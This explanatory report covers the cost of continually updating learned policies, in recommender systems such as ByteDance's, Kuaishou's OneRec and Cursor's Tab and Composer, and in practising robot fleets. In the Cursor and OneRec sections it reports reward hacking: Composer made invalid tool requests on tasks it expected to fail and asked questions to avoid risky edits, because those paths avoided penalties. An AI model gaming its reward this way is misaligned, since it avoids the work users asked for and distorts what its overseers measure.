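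This shortcut does not work for a model that consists mainly of shared weights, because training can change all of them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter programming model from the code editor company Cursor. Only 32 billion parameters are active for any one token, which reduces the computing needed for training and use, but a full copy of the model is still about a terabyte, even at one byte per parameter.

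Finally, the operator has to keep an old version in case a machine fails or an update turns out badly. Saving several terabytes takes a lot of memory and disk space, so ByteDance did it only once a day. Liu and colleagues estimated the risk for a model spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One machine would fail about every ten days, and the model would lose up to a day of feedback from 15,000 of its 15 million daily users. They found almost no loss of quality from saving once a day.

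### Why on-policy data expire

Tastes change, so old records become less useful in any recommender. In reinforcement learning, records also become outdated because the policy changes. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this for Cursor Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They train it with a policy gradient, which calculates how to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to increase its average reward $J$:

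$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The formula averages over actions that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses. After one update, all existing records come from the previous policy, so the formula no longer applies to them exactly.

Inverse propensity weights can correct for this if the system saved the probability of showing each item. Suppose a policy shows clip B 10% of the time and clip A otherwise, and an update raises B's share to 20%. Each old record of B gets a weight of 2, and each record of A gets 0.89. With these weights, 10,000 old records are about as informative as 9,000 new ones. If later updates raise B's share to 90%, the weights become 9 and 0.11, and the same 10,000 records are only as informative as about 1,200 new ones. The operator can keep using old records for a while, but they become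 less informative with each update, and this happens sooner when the policy improves quickly.

The operator can only collect new on-policy data by showing users the new policy's recommendations. Supervised retraining does not require this, because a model that predicts clicks can learn from clicks on another system's recommendations.

### Saving work with a neural linear bandit

Adding exploration to a large ranking model through Thompson sampling takes further computation, because the method needs an uncertainty estimate for every prediction. Su and colleagues used the disagreement among five copies of the model as a reference estimate, but for their live test they chose the neural linear bandit, which needs less computation.

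The ranking model predicts whether a viewer will finish a video. Its last layer turns each pair of viewer and video into a list of 128 numbers, $\phi$. The bandit keeps a matrix with 128 rows and 128 columns that summarizes all the pairs seen so far:

$$\Sigma = \varepsilon I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The variance of a new prediction is

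$$\sigma^2 \phi^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \phi$$

where σ² sets the overall scale. The variance is small if the system has seen many similar pairs. Thompson sampling then draws each video's score from a normal distribution with this variance, centered on the model's ordinary prediction.

Adding one record to the 128 × 128 matrix changes 16,384 entries. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of 128³, or about 2 million, operations, which is 128 times as many. Su and colleagues therefore add every record during training but invert the matrix only once, at the end of each training run. The serving machines use that inverse until the next model arrives. Most industrial recommenders receive a new model once or a few times a day.

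They also reduced computation by taking the bandit's average prediction from the existing model instead of refitting a separate model to all past records. For the matrix inversion, they chose a pseudo-inverse over Cholesky decomposition because it was faster in their comparison, although it was less accurate.

Because inversions are so rare, a video's uncertainty cannot fall between releases, however many people watch it. Suppose a new video is so unusual that the system can learn about it only from its own showings. It has 100 showings before one inversion and 9,900 more before the next. Its uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, should fall to a tenth of its earlier value, but the serving machines keep using the old figure, so they keep exploring a video that the system already has plenty of data on.

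Sending out the matrix more often would not fully solve this. The matrix takes up only about 64 kilobytes, but it has to match the network that produces the 128 numbers, and that network keeps changing during training. These changes also make the matrix less accurate, because last week's records were added using last week's version of the 128 numbers and the system does not recalculate them. The system also does not remove old records, so it can assign very little uncertainty to a kind of video even if viewers' tastes have changed.

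The estimates were still useful. Like the five-copy reference, they showed more uncertainty for newer and less popular videos. In a six-week test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, positive responses to videos less than an hour old rose by 1.5%, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. The control group used the ranking model without the bandit, so the test doesn't measure how much more the company would have gained by updating the uncertainty more often.

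### What fresher parameters were worth at ByteDance

Liu and colleagues at ByteDance measured the value of frequent updates for a model trained without reinforcement learning. They trained the model on the first five days of a public seven-day advertising dataset, then continued training it on the last two. At regular intervals, they copied the new parameters to a second model that made the predictions. They measured the quality of those predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

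| Time between copies | AUC with continued training | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Copying every hour instead of every five hours improved AUC by 0.12 points. Copying every half hour doubled the number of transfers but added only 0.02 points, not much more than the margins of error. More frequent copying also increases the total amount of data sent. If a popular video's entry changes every minute, a system that copies every minute sends it 60 times an hour, while one that copies hourly sends it once.

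In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continual training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues concluded that updates should be as frequent as computing costs and reliability allow, and ByteDance moved to copying table entries about once a minute. But the live test compared continual training only with batch training, so it does not show that updating every minute is better than every hour.

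### What reinforcement learning adds at Kuaishou

Kuaishou's experience with OneRec makes it possible to separate some of the extra costs and gains of reinforcement learning. OneRec, a generative recommender, produces a short code for the next video one token at a time, much as a language model produces text. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes training on 90 servers, each with eight GPUs, which processed about 18 billion records a day. The system handled about a quarter of requests on apps with 400 million daily users.

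Most of this training is supervised. The model learns to predict which videos people watched, and this continues on live data after its initial training. Reinforcement learning runs at the same time but uses only 1% of users. For each of these users, a separate service generates 512 candidate videos, a reward model scores them all, and the results go back to the training system. The service receives new parameters every 1,000 training steps. *OneLoc* (2025), which describes a similar recommender for Kuaishou's local services, also includes a separate reward component.

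Generating candidates for even 1% of users creates a lot of work. If each user contributes one record, 1,000 ordinary records lead to 5,120 generated candidates, or 512 for each of the 10 selected users. Extending the method to all 1,000 users would produce 512,000 candidates. The OneRec-V2 report attributes the 1% share to limited resources.

Generating more candidates helped only up to a point. In OneRec tests that rewarded the predicted chance of viewing, 128 candidates per user raised time spent in the app by 1.49% compared with Kuaishou's older recommender, and 512 raised it by 1.82%. Using 2,048 candidates raised it by 1.78% and took four times as much generating and scoring as 512. Generating candidates with the current policy instead of the original pretrained model improved the predicted reward by 5.6%, but the gain in app time rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The OneRec paper attributes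 this to slight reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward, and such errors make fresh data less valuable.

Reinforcement learning also caused a fault in which more than half of the codes that the model generated no longer matched any video. The engineers had to add a reward for valid codes, which raised their share to 95%.

Reinforcement learning with a broader reward, which combined several kinds of predicted response, increased time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.26% and in Kuaishou Lite by 0.22%, compared with the same model without reinforcement learning. Kuaishou considers a change of 0.1% statistically significant. On apps of this size, these gains add up to a lot of viewing time.

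### Cheaper rewards from real viewers

OneRec-V2's predecessor used about 98% of its computing to process each user's history and only 2% to predict the next video. OneRec-V2 introduced a new design that cut total computing by 94% with about the same prediction error. This saving applies to supervised training too.

The second change was to take rewards from what viewers did, which avoids generating and scoring extra candidates. A video gets a reward of 1 if its viewing time, adjusted for the video's length, is in the top quarter, and −1 if the viewer marks it as disliked. All other videos get 0. Compared with the first version of OneRec, real feedback increased time in the main app by 0.30% and the reward model increased it by 0.27%. But the change in reward also affected what the policy learned to do. Comments rose by only 0.9% with real feedback, compared with 15.5% with the reward model,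 because viewing time is a poor predictor of how likely people are to comment.

Learning from real feedback works best if the policy serves enough people to produce its own data. While OneRec had little traffic, nearly all of its records came from the older recommender. Once it handled a quarter of requests, the engineers tested the effect of including its own records, keeping the total number of records about the same. This raised the gain in time spent from 0.17% to 0.23% on the main app and from 0.16% to 0.35% on Kuaishou Lite. On the main app, a 0.9% loss in videos viewed became a 0.7% gain. The difference in time spent on the main app is smaller than the 0.1 percentage points that Kuaishou considers significant, so the evidence that on-policy data helps is stronger on Kuaishou Lite.

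A recommender trained on real user feedback still needs to explore. In a separate test in which OneRec-V2 handled every request, new videos got 45% fewer views on the main app and 37% fewer on Kuaishou Lite than with the first version. The report calls this a critical challenge.

Unstable training can also waste computing. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* that standard methods often make generative recommenders unstable and their recommendations worse. One cause is how these methods handle videos with a negative reward. If the old and new policies both give a disliked video a probability of 0.1%, the standard update divides by that probability. This multiplies the update's effect by 1,000, although there is little to gain from a large change to a video the policy almost never shows. For negative rewards,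 Kuaishou's alternative, gradient-bounded policy optimization, divides by at least one minus the current probability, which is 99.9% here. Zheng and colleagues found it more stable than competing methods on public datasets, with competitive accuracy. They used a fixed model to supply the rewards, so their results don't show how much computing the method would save on a live service.

### Updating code suggestions several times a day

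Cursor trains on its users' responses at much shorter intervals than a typical language-model company. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and it can offer a suggestion or stay silent. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

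$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the policy should make a suggestion only if the chance is above 25%.

Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next training step. At two hours per step, each version receives about 33 million requests before the next one replaces it. Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they did not want.

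Cursor later applied the method to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that includes collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions, turning them into rewards, updating the model's weights and testing the result before release. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. In a live comparison, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

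Users usually respond to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer waits as the model takes on longer tasks and people check its work only every few hours. Each response should then be more informative, because the user judges a finished result, but the company will get fewer of them. Unless it updates the model less often, more of its data will come from outdated policies.

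Engineers must also keep maintaining the reward after release. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a negative reward, so engineers had to count these examples as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward again. A supervised model that only predicts which edits users will keep has no such incentive to avoid writing code.

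### Costs that companies do not publish

None of these companies gives the cost of its updates in money. ByteDance estimated how much data it had to copy, but not how many machines it used for training. Su and colleagues compared the speed of two ways to invert a matrix without giving the cost of the whole system. Cursor published its traffic and the length of its update cycles, but neither of its two posts gives the number of GPUs.

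Kuaishou reports that OneRec cost 10.6% as much to operate as its older recommender. This ratio covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the company spent on supervised retraining or how much reinforcement learning added to the cost. It also includes savings in communication and storage that have little to do with how the model learns.

The published hardware figures allow a rough estimate of the training cost. If all 720 of OneRec's training GPUs ran all day at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, they would cost about $35,000 a day, or $13 million a year. With 400 million daily users, that is less than a hundredth of a cent per user per day. The estimate excludes storage, the machines that serve users, candidate generation, and staff.

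A smaller site would spend less on training because it has fewer records to process. But it would still need systems to join records, copy parameters and save old versions, and engineers to maintain those systems. It would also have far fewer users to spread those costs over.

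## Why continual updating is expensive on robots

People who use a video app produce training records for it while they browse. A robot produces records only by making attempts in real time, and somebody usually has to put the scene back in order before the next one. The cost of a round of learning is roughly

$$\text{cost} = H\,c_{\text{robot}} + P\,w + G\,c_{\text{GPU}} + \text{wear and materials}$$

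where $H$ is the number of robot-hours, $P$ the hours of human work and $G$ the hours of GPU time, and $c_{\text{robot}}$, $w$ and $c_{\text{GPU}}$ are their hourly prices. A robot that keeps learning incurs this cost again in every round.

### What each attempt uses up

Robot time includes waiting as well as moving. In the RL Token experiments, for example, collecting 15 minutes of data took two hours.

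Much of the waiting is for people to reset the scene and judge whether the attempt succeeded. A reset may only mean unfolding a shirt, but some tasks use up materials, such as the fruit a robot needs each time it practices making juice. Interventions demand more attention than resets because the operator has to watch the whole attempt to notice when it starts to go wrong.

Practice also wears out the machine, as it did the feet of the small walking robot described earlier. Researchers seldom account for this wear. According to *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), earlier methods may limit the number of interventions, but none of them considers robot time, wear and human attention together when choosing what to practice next. This can lead to poor choices. Suppose one exercise should raise the success rate by 0.2 points and takes ten minutes, while another should raise it by 0.1 points and takes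 two. A robot that compares only the gain per attempt will choose the first, although the second gains two and a half times as much per minute.

Faster computing helps only up to a point. The software platform RLinf lets a robot collect data while the model trains. With a large vision-language-action model (VLA), this cut the time per training update from 45 seconds to 7.9, but the time per robot attempt only from 45 seconds to 37.5.

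### RECAP: practice in rounds

Google researchers ran some of the best-known early experiments with groups of robots. In work published from 2016, they collected data on a large scale to teach robots to grasp objects, and in 2018 their QT-Opt system trained a shared grasping policy with reinforcement learning. In 2023 they reported on a fleet of mobile robots that sorted waste in office buildings. Each of these systems learned one kind of task, and most of the tasks were short. More recent fleets start from a pretrained VLA and practice tasks that last several minutes, so each attempt takes longer and leaves more to reset.

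RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues developed at Physical Intelligence, begins with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, the procedure is:

1. Engineers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task, so that it is competent enough to practice.
2. Robots attempt the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
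3. Engineers retrain the value function, which produces the value estimates, on all the data for the task so far.
4. They use its estimates to label every action as good or bad, retrain the policy with those labels, and return to step 2.

The same reward works for every task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

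The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large. During an attempt that is going well, the value estimate is therefore minus the number of steps still needed. The label depends on the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the value estimate for what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the estimate is −6,000, meaning two minutes of work remain at 50 steps per second. If the estimate is −5,900 one second later, the advantage is −50 − 5,900 + 6,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original estimate. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the estimate had become −6,100, the advantage would be −150.

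Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive," and the rest get "Advantage: negative." The model learns to produce both kinds of action, but in use it always receives the positive label. Failed attempts are useful too because they show the model which actions belong with the negative label.

Amin and colleagues always give operators' corrections the positive label, though they acknowledge that operators do not always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt an attempt. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, which suggests that labeling every correction positive is a real weakness.

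RECAP still produced large improvements. Compared with the same model fine-tuned on selected data for each task, it more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

The benefit of a single round was less predictable. The T-shirt robots succeeded more than 90% of the time after one round, and the second mainly made them faster. Over both rounds, their successes per hour rose by 50%. For box assembly, the success rate rose in both rounds, but successes per hour fell in the first before doubling in the second.

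Practice can also remove a specific fault. In a separate test, a robot often failed to fold a shirt with its collar centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections from operators, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues list naive exploration as a limitation, in addition to the human work. The robot finds new behavior only through random variation in its actions and operators' corrections.

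### The price of one round

Each round of box assembly consisted of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with an operator ready to intervene. Each attempt was limited to 10 minutes, so all 960 took at most 160 robot-hours, not counting the time between them. At five minutes each, they would take 80 hours. Retraining averaged about 200 hours on H100 GPUs across tasks, with individual cases ranging from 20 to 520 hours.

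GPU rental prices depend on the contract. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for H100s rented on demand, with a median near $3.39. Amazon's cloud service charges $5.97 an hour for reserved, prepaid capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). One-year contracts cost less, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that their hourly price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

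Robot and labor costs vary too much between sites for a standard price, so the estimate below assumes a $50,000 robot that lasts 10,000 hours, or $5 an hour, and an operator who earns $25 an hour. Each supervised attempt needs one operator's full attention, for a total of 60 operator hours. One operator can look after four robots during the autonomous attempts, which adds another 25 operator hours.

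| Part of the cost | Amount | Hourly price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 hours | $25 (assumed) | $2,125 |
| Robots | 160 hours | $5 (assumed) | $800 |
| Retraining | 200 GPU-hours | $3.39 | $678 |

Human work accounts for 59% of this total and computing for 19%. If the attempts took half as long, human work would still cost the most, at about $1,060. Computing would then cost more than human work only if GPUs cost more than about $5.30 an hour, as Amazon's do at $5.97. At the median GPU price, computing costs more than robots and people combined only if the two together cost less than $4.24 per robot-hour.

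Computing becomes a larger expense as the rounds continue. To avoid drift, Amin and colleagues restart each time from the pretrained model and train on all the data collected for the task. If each round adds the same amount of data and computing grows in proportion, the fifth round takes five times as much computing as the first, and all five together take 15 times as much. The robots also need GPUs to run the policy. One H100 per robot would add up to 160 GPU-hours per round, almost as many as the retraining.

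### Four robots instead of one

A larger fleet collects data faster, but it does not necessarily need fewer total robot-hours. *SOP* (2026) presents a system that AGIBOT, a robot maker, tested with one, two and four robots. The robots send their experience and operators' corrections to the cloud, where a shared model trains continually, and they receive new parameters within minutes. The system can use RECAP, or HG-DAgger, which trains the policy to copy operators' corrections.

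Multiplying the number of robots by the time to reach 80% success gives the robot time, assuming that every robot worked throughout:

| Robots | Time to 80% success | Robot time | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 minutes | 2.9 hours | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 minutes | 4.2 hours | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 minutes | 4.8 hours | 92.5% |

Four robots finished 2.4 times sooner than one but used 65% more total robot time. The accompanying paper, *SOP* (2026), describes performance as growing "near-linearly" with the number of robots. That is a generous description of these times, since four robots would have needed only 43 minutes with perfectly linear scaling.

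At the prices assumed above, four robots are cheaper than one only if each operator can look after at least two robots. One robot with one operator costs about $87 to reach 80%. Four robots cost $54 with one operator, $84 with two and $114 with three.

After three hours, the four robots also had a higher success rate than the single robot, but they had gathered up to four times as much experience. AGIBOT attributes part of the gain to variety, because a policy that learns from several robots is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Training a single robot for 12 hours would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

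AGIBOT also compared practice with more pretraining. Three hours of on-policy practice improved performance by about 30%, while increasing the pretraining data from 80 to 160 hours improved it by 4%. This is a strong argument for paying for practice once a model has learned the basics. But the policies with more pretraining still performed better in the end, so practice did not replace pretraining.

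### Sixteen robots and 652 hours of earlier data

*Learning while Deploying*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the same kind of system to train one policy for eight tasks. Four of the 16 robots restocked groceries, and three worked on each of four longer tasks: making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes. Online practice lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. The only reward was 1 for success, and operators intervened when they thought it necessary. Wang and colleagues trained on these interventions but did not report how many there were.

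The average score was 0.76 for a policy that had only imitated demonstrations, 0.88 after offline reinforcement learning and 0.95 after the four hours of practice. The score gives partial credit for completed steps on the long tasks, so 0.95 does not mean that 95% of attempts succeeded. On those tasks, the final policy was about 24 seconds faster than the imitation-only policy.

The four hours don't include most of the work. Before practice began, the policy trained on 652.5 hours of recorded data, including 337 hours of demonstrations and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored how the tasks could go wrong. People therefore controlled the robots for about 525 hours, nearly nine times as long as the robots practiced online.

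Wang and colleagues did not vary the size of the fleet, so their results do not show whether 16 robots are more economical than four. They do show that the improvement from a given amount of robot time depends on the learning method. HG-DAgger raised the score from 0.76 to 0.85 with about 60 robot-hours, while a version of RECAP adapted to all eight tasks reached the same score with about 120. Their own method raised the score by twice as much with 60 robot-hours, though it also used the recordings of failures and of earlier policies.

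### Ninety-six robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* provides the best data on large fleets. In its main run, 96 robots packed phones into boxes for just under seven hours, excluding a lunch break. They made 9,834 attempts in about 660 robot-hours, which would have taken a single robot four weeks of continuous work. Operators reset the scenes, labeled the results and watched for danger, but did not correct the robots.

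The 30 technical faults, about two-thirds of them in computers or networks, took up only 8.3 robot-hours, or 1.3% of the total. A failed robot restarted without stopping the others. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have completed 14% fewer attempts if every robot had stopped for five minutes after each fault.

Resets and other pauses wasted far more. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time, which left more than 200 robot-hours idle. A typical attempt took 3.2 minutes, and each robot started a new one about every 4.1 minutes. If a person is busy for the 0.9 minutes between attempts, one person can keep about 4.5 robots working, and the fleet needs about 21 people. At the earlier prices, the people would cost about $3,600 and the robots about $3,300. The 48 GPUs were an older type than the H100 and would cost less than $1,300 even at H100 prices.

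The researchers also trained with smaller fleets, giving each robot the same amount of time. The robot-hours below assume this was as long as in the main run. The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time.

| Robots | Robot-hours | Success rate | Robot-hours per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55 | 70.8% | none gained |
| 16 | 110 | 86.7% | 15 |
| 32 | 220 | 92.5% | 17 |
| 64 | 440 | 95.0% | 28 |
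| 96 | 660 | 98.3% | 34 |

Above 16 robots, each additional point took more robot time. The difference between 64 and 96 robots is also uncertain, because it amounts to only four failures in 120 test attempts. But with eight robots the policy got worse, so a small fleet can cost less and still waste money. The researchers suspect that the eight robots did not collect enough varied successes for the policy to learn from. Because larger fleets also collected more data, the experiment cannot show whether eight robots would have caught up if they had practiced longer.

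A high price per percentage point of improvement may be worth paying. Going from 16 robots to 96 reduced failures from 13.3% to 1.7%. The extra 550 robot-hours would cost about $5,800 in robot time and labor. If each failure costs $1 to fix, the improvement pays for itself after about 50,000 phones. One robot would take about 3,400 hours to pack that many, while the fleet of 96 would take about 36. All the robots share the policy, so a larger fleet spreads the cost of each improvement over more work, much as a large recommender spreads it over more users.

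Both studies indicate that adding robots shortens the wait and can improve the final policy, but does not reduce the robot time needed for a given improvement. Larger fleets reduce labor only if each person can look after more robots.

In the same study, HG-DAgger, which depends on human corrections, raised the success rate on assembling a stool from 63% to 80% with eight robots but left it at 63% with 16. The researchers suggest that there may have been too few people to monitor the larger fleet.

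Before the main run began, operators had also raised the phone-packing policy's success rate from 1.7% to 79.2% by correcting the robots. The data for this included 978 successful attempts, in which people controlled the robot 58% of the time. At two and a half minutes per attempt, that is about 24 hours of human control. The robots then gained the last 19 percentage points without corrections.

### How far newer methods have cut the cost

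Some methods now need little robot time. In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to pick up a thin moisturizer container and insert it into its base. Their method discards failed attempts and imitates successful ones, including those an operator rescued. After 1.5 hours of training, the robot succeeded in 80% of tests.

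That result depended on people. Without their corrections, the success rate fell from 80% to 0%. When a learned classifier judged the attempts instead of a person, the success rate fell to 60%, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook failures for successes. With only ten tests per result, chance could explain the drop to 60% but not the drop to 0%.

Corrections can also save robot time. In the 96-robot study, researchers tried RL Token on a single robot that had to plug in a charger and put away a phone. Its success rate rose from 60% to 76% after about 70 attempts, with an operator in control roughly 40% of the time. Without corrections, the success rate reached 90% with a fleet of four robots but fell to 40% with two.

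*UniIntervene* (2026) describes software that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and steers it toward a state from which it can recover. On five real tasks, the software needed 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, a version of SERL that learns from corrections, and average success improved by 8.6%.

The need for corrections also falls during training. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), an operator controlled 15% to 20% of the robot's steps at first and 0% to 3% near the end. But one trained operator supervised every run from start to finish, and an operator has to be paid for time spent watching as well as time spent steering.

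Fewer interventions save money when they free the operator to look after other robots. If a person steers each robot for a fraction $f$ of the time and resets and labels for a fraction $r$, the number of robots that the person can handle is at most

$$n = \frac{1}{f + r}$$

In the 96-robot run, $r$ was about 0.22. Reducing $f$ from 20% to 3% would raise the limit from 2.4 robots to 4. Removing the remaining interventions would raise it only to 4.5, but halving the time for resets and labels instead would raise it to about 7. So once a policy is fairly good, reducing the time for resets and labels helps more than reducing interventions. The formula assumes that two robots never need help at once, so the real limits would be lower.

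Robots can do some resets themselves. *Practice Is Not Free* cites an experiment in which a robotic hand practiced for more than 60 hours without human resets, because the end of one task set up the start of another. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), vision-language models run the whole practice loop. The paper also lists earlier methods that either train a robot to undo its own work or use a second robot as a teacher.

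These methods replace human work with robot time. Suppose undoing a 3.2-minute task takes the robot another 3.2 minutes. At the assumed prices, that costs about 27 cents, compared with about 45 cents for a person's 0.9-minute reset, including the time the robot spends waiting. But the robot completes only about nine attempts an hour instead of 15, and each attempt it learns from causes more wear. A robot can also undo only some tasks, such as packing a phone, and not others, such as slicing an orange.

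Mixing human and robot control also causes a problem with labels. If an operator rescues a failing attempt, a success label also rewards the mistake that made the rescue necessary. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the label only to what the robot does after the last intervention. In three two-armed tasks, its best policies raised success from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88% and from 12% to 38%. Even after practice with expert help, the robot still failed most attempts at the last task, which was to put three items into a bag and close its drawstring.

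The value of that help also depends on the operator's skill. In the 96-robot study, six operators packed phones by remote control with success rates from 25% to 95%, averaging 75%. The trained policy reached 98.3%. As a robot gets better than its operators, their corrections become less useful, but it still needs someone to recognize a failure and clear the table.

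## How often to update and how to check each update

The simplest way to spend less on updates is to make fewer of them, and many operators make none. According to *Position* (2026), engineers usually train a reinforcement learning policy in advance and freeze it at release, while the world keeps changing. The paper argues for continued learning because the real world is too large for a policy to learn all of it beforehand. The main argument for freezing is that an update can make a working policy worse.

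### How a working policy gets worse

The fleet of eight phone-packing robots described earlier succeeded less often after its practice than before. Forgetting is a common cause of such declines. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so training on new records can worsen its behavior in situations those records don't cover.

A policy that learns online is especially prone to forgetting because it also determines which situations it practices. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied this in NetHack, a long computer game set in a dungeon. The pretrained policy could already handle later parts of the game, but when it started learning from its own games, it rarely got that far at first, so its updates improved the opening and damaged the rest. With standard protections against forgetting,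 such as a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy, the score rose to over 10,000 points, compared with about 5,000 for the best earlier neural network. RECAP restarts from its pretrained model in every round, which serves a similar purpose.

A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained one network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a simple linear model achieves. The later tasks were no harder, so a new network would have done better. The researchers prevented the decline by continually resetting a small share of the network's least-used units. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in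 Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found several independent causes, and fixing only one was often not enough. Combining two common training techniques, layer normalization and weight decay, worked well.

In a recommender, the training data can also deteriorate. Suppose two clips are equally appealing and each has one click. The system shows each clip in proportion to its past clicks and updates the proportions after every new click. After many showings, clip A's share of the clicks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Half the time, one of the clips ends up with more than three-quarters of the clicks. The system then has a lot of data favoring that clip, even though viewers like both equally.

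The recommender trains on choices that it shaped, which creates a feedback loop. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2018 report that recommendations accounted for over 70% of views on YouTube, so most of the viewing data there already reflected an earlier model's choices. The best measurement in a live system is Chen and Hegde's test on a TV streaming platform, where ordinary home page data were spread much less evenly across popular programs than data from random recommendations. Some of that difference is legitimate, since a good recommender shows popular programs more often. But engagement rose when the platform used the random data to help choose titles, which suggests that the loop had kept people from seeing programs they wanted.

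### The cheapest interval

Suppose an update costs *C*, and the daily loss from using an outdated policy grows by *d* each day. After *t* days the policy is losing *dt* per day, so over an interval of *T* days it loses a total of *dT*²/2. The average cost per day is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + *d*/2, is zero:

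$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{d}}$$

If an update costs $2,000 and the daily loss grows by $1,000 each day, the best interval is two days.

| Days between updates | Updating, per day | Staleness, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 7 | $286 | $3,500 | $3,786 |

The operator does not need precise figures, because an interval half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25% more. Because of the square root, cutting the cost of each update to a quarter only halves the best interval.

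A robot that packs the same phone every day becomes outdated much more slowly. If a round of practice costs $3,600, close to the earlier estimate for box assembly, and the daily loss grows by $10 each day, the best interval between updates is about 27 days.

An operator can measure *d* by leaving an old version in place for a few users and tracking how far its performance falls behind the current version's. The formula assumes that this gap grows linearly, which fits ByteDance's results fairly well over a few hours. Copying parameters every hour instead of every five hours cut the average age of the model by two hours and improved its predictions by 0.12 points. At that rate, going from an hour to half an hour should add 0.015 points, and the measured gain was 0.02. Over months, the gap probably grows more slowly because the loss can't exceed what the policy was earning, so the formula overstates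 the loss from waiting that long.

### When an update may fail

If each update has a probability *p* of being bad, and a bad one costs *L*, the expected cost of an update is *C* + *pL*. A $2,000 update with a 2% chance of losing $100,000 therefore has an expected cost of $4,000, which raises the best interval between updates from 2 days to 2.8.

This calculation treats *p* as fixed, but it usually falls as more data accumulate between updates. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, analyze a learner whose policy improves by an average of $\mu$ per day, with random variation of size $\sigma$. The chance that a policy trained $h$ days later is worse than the current one is

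$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\right)$$

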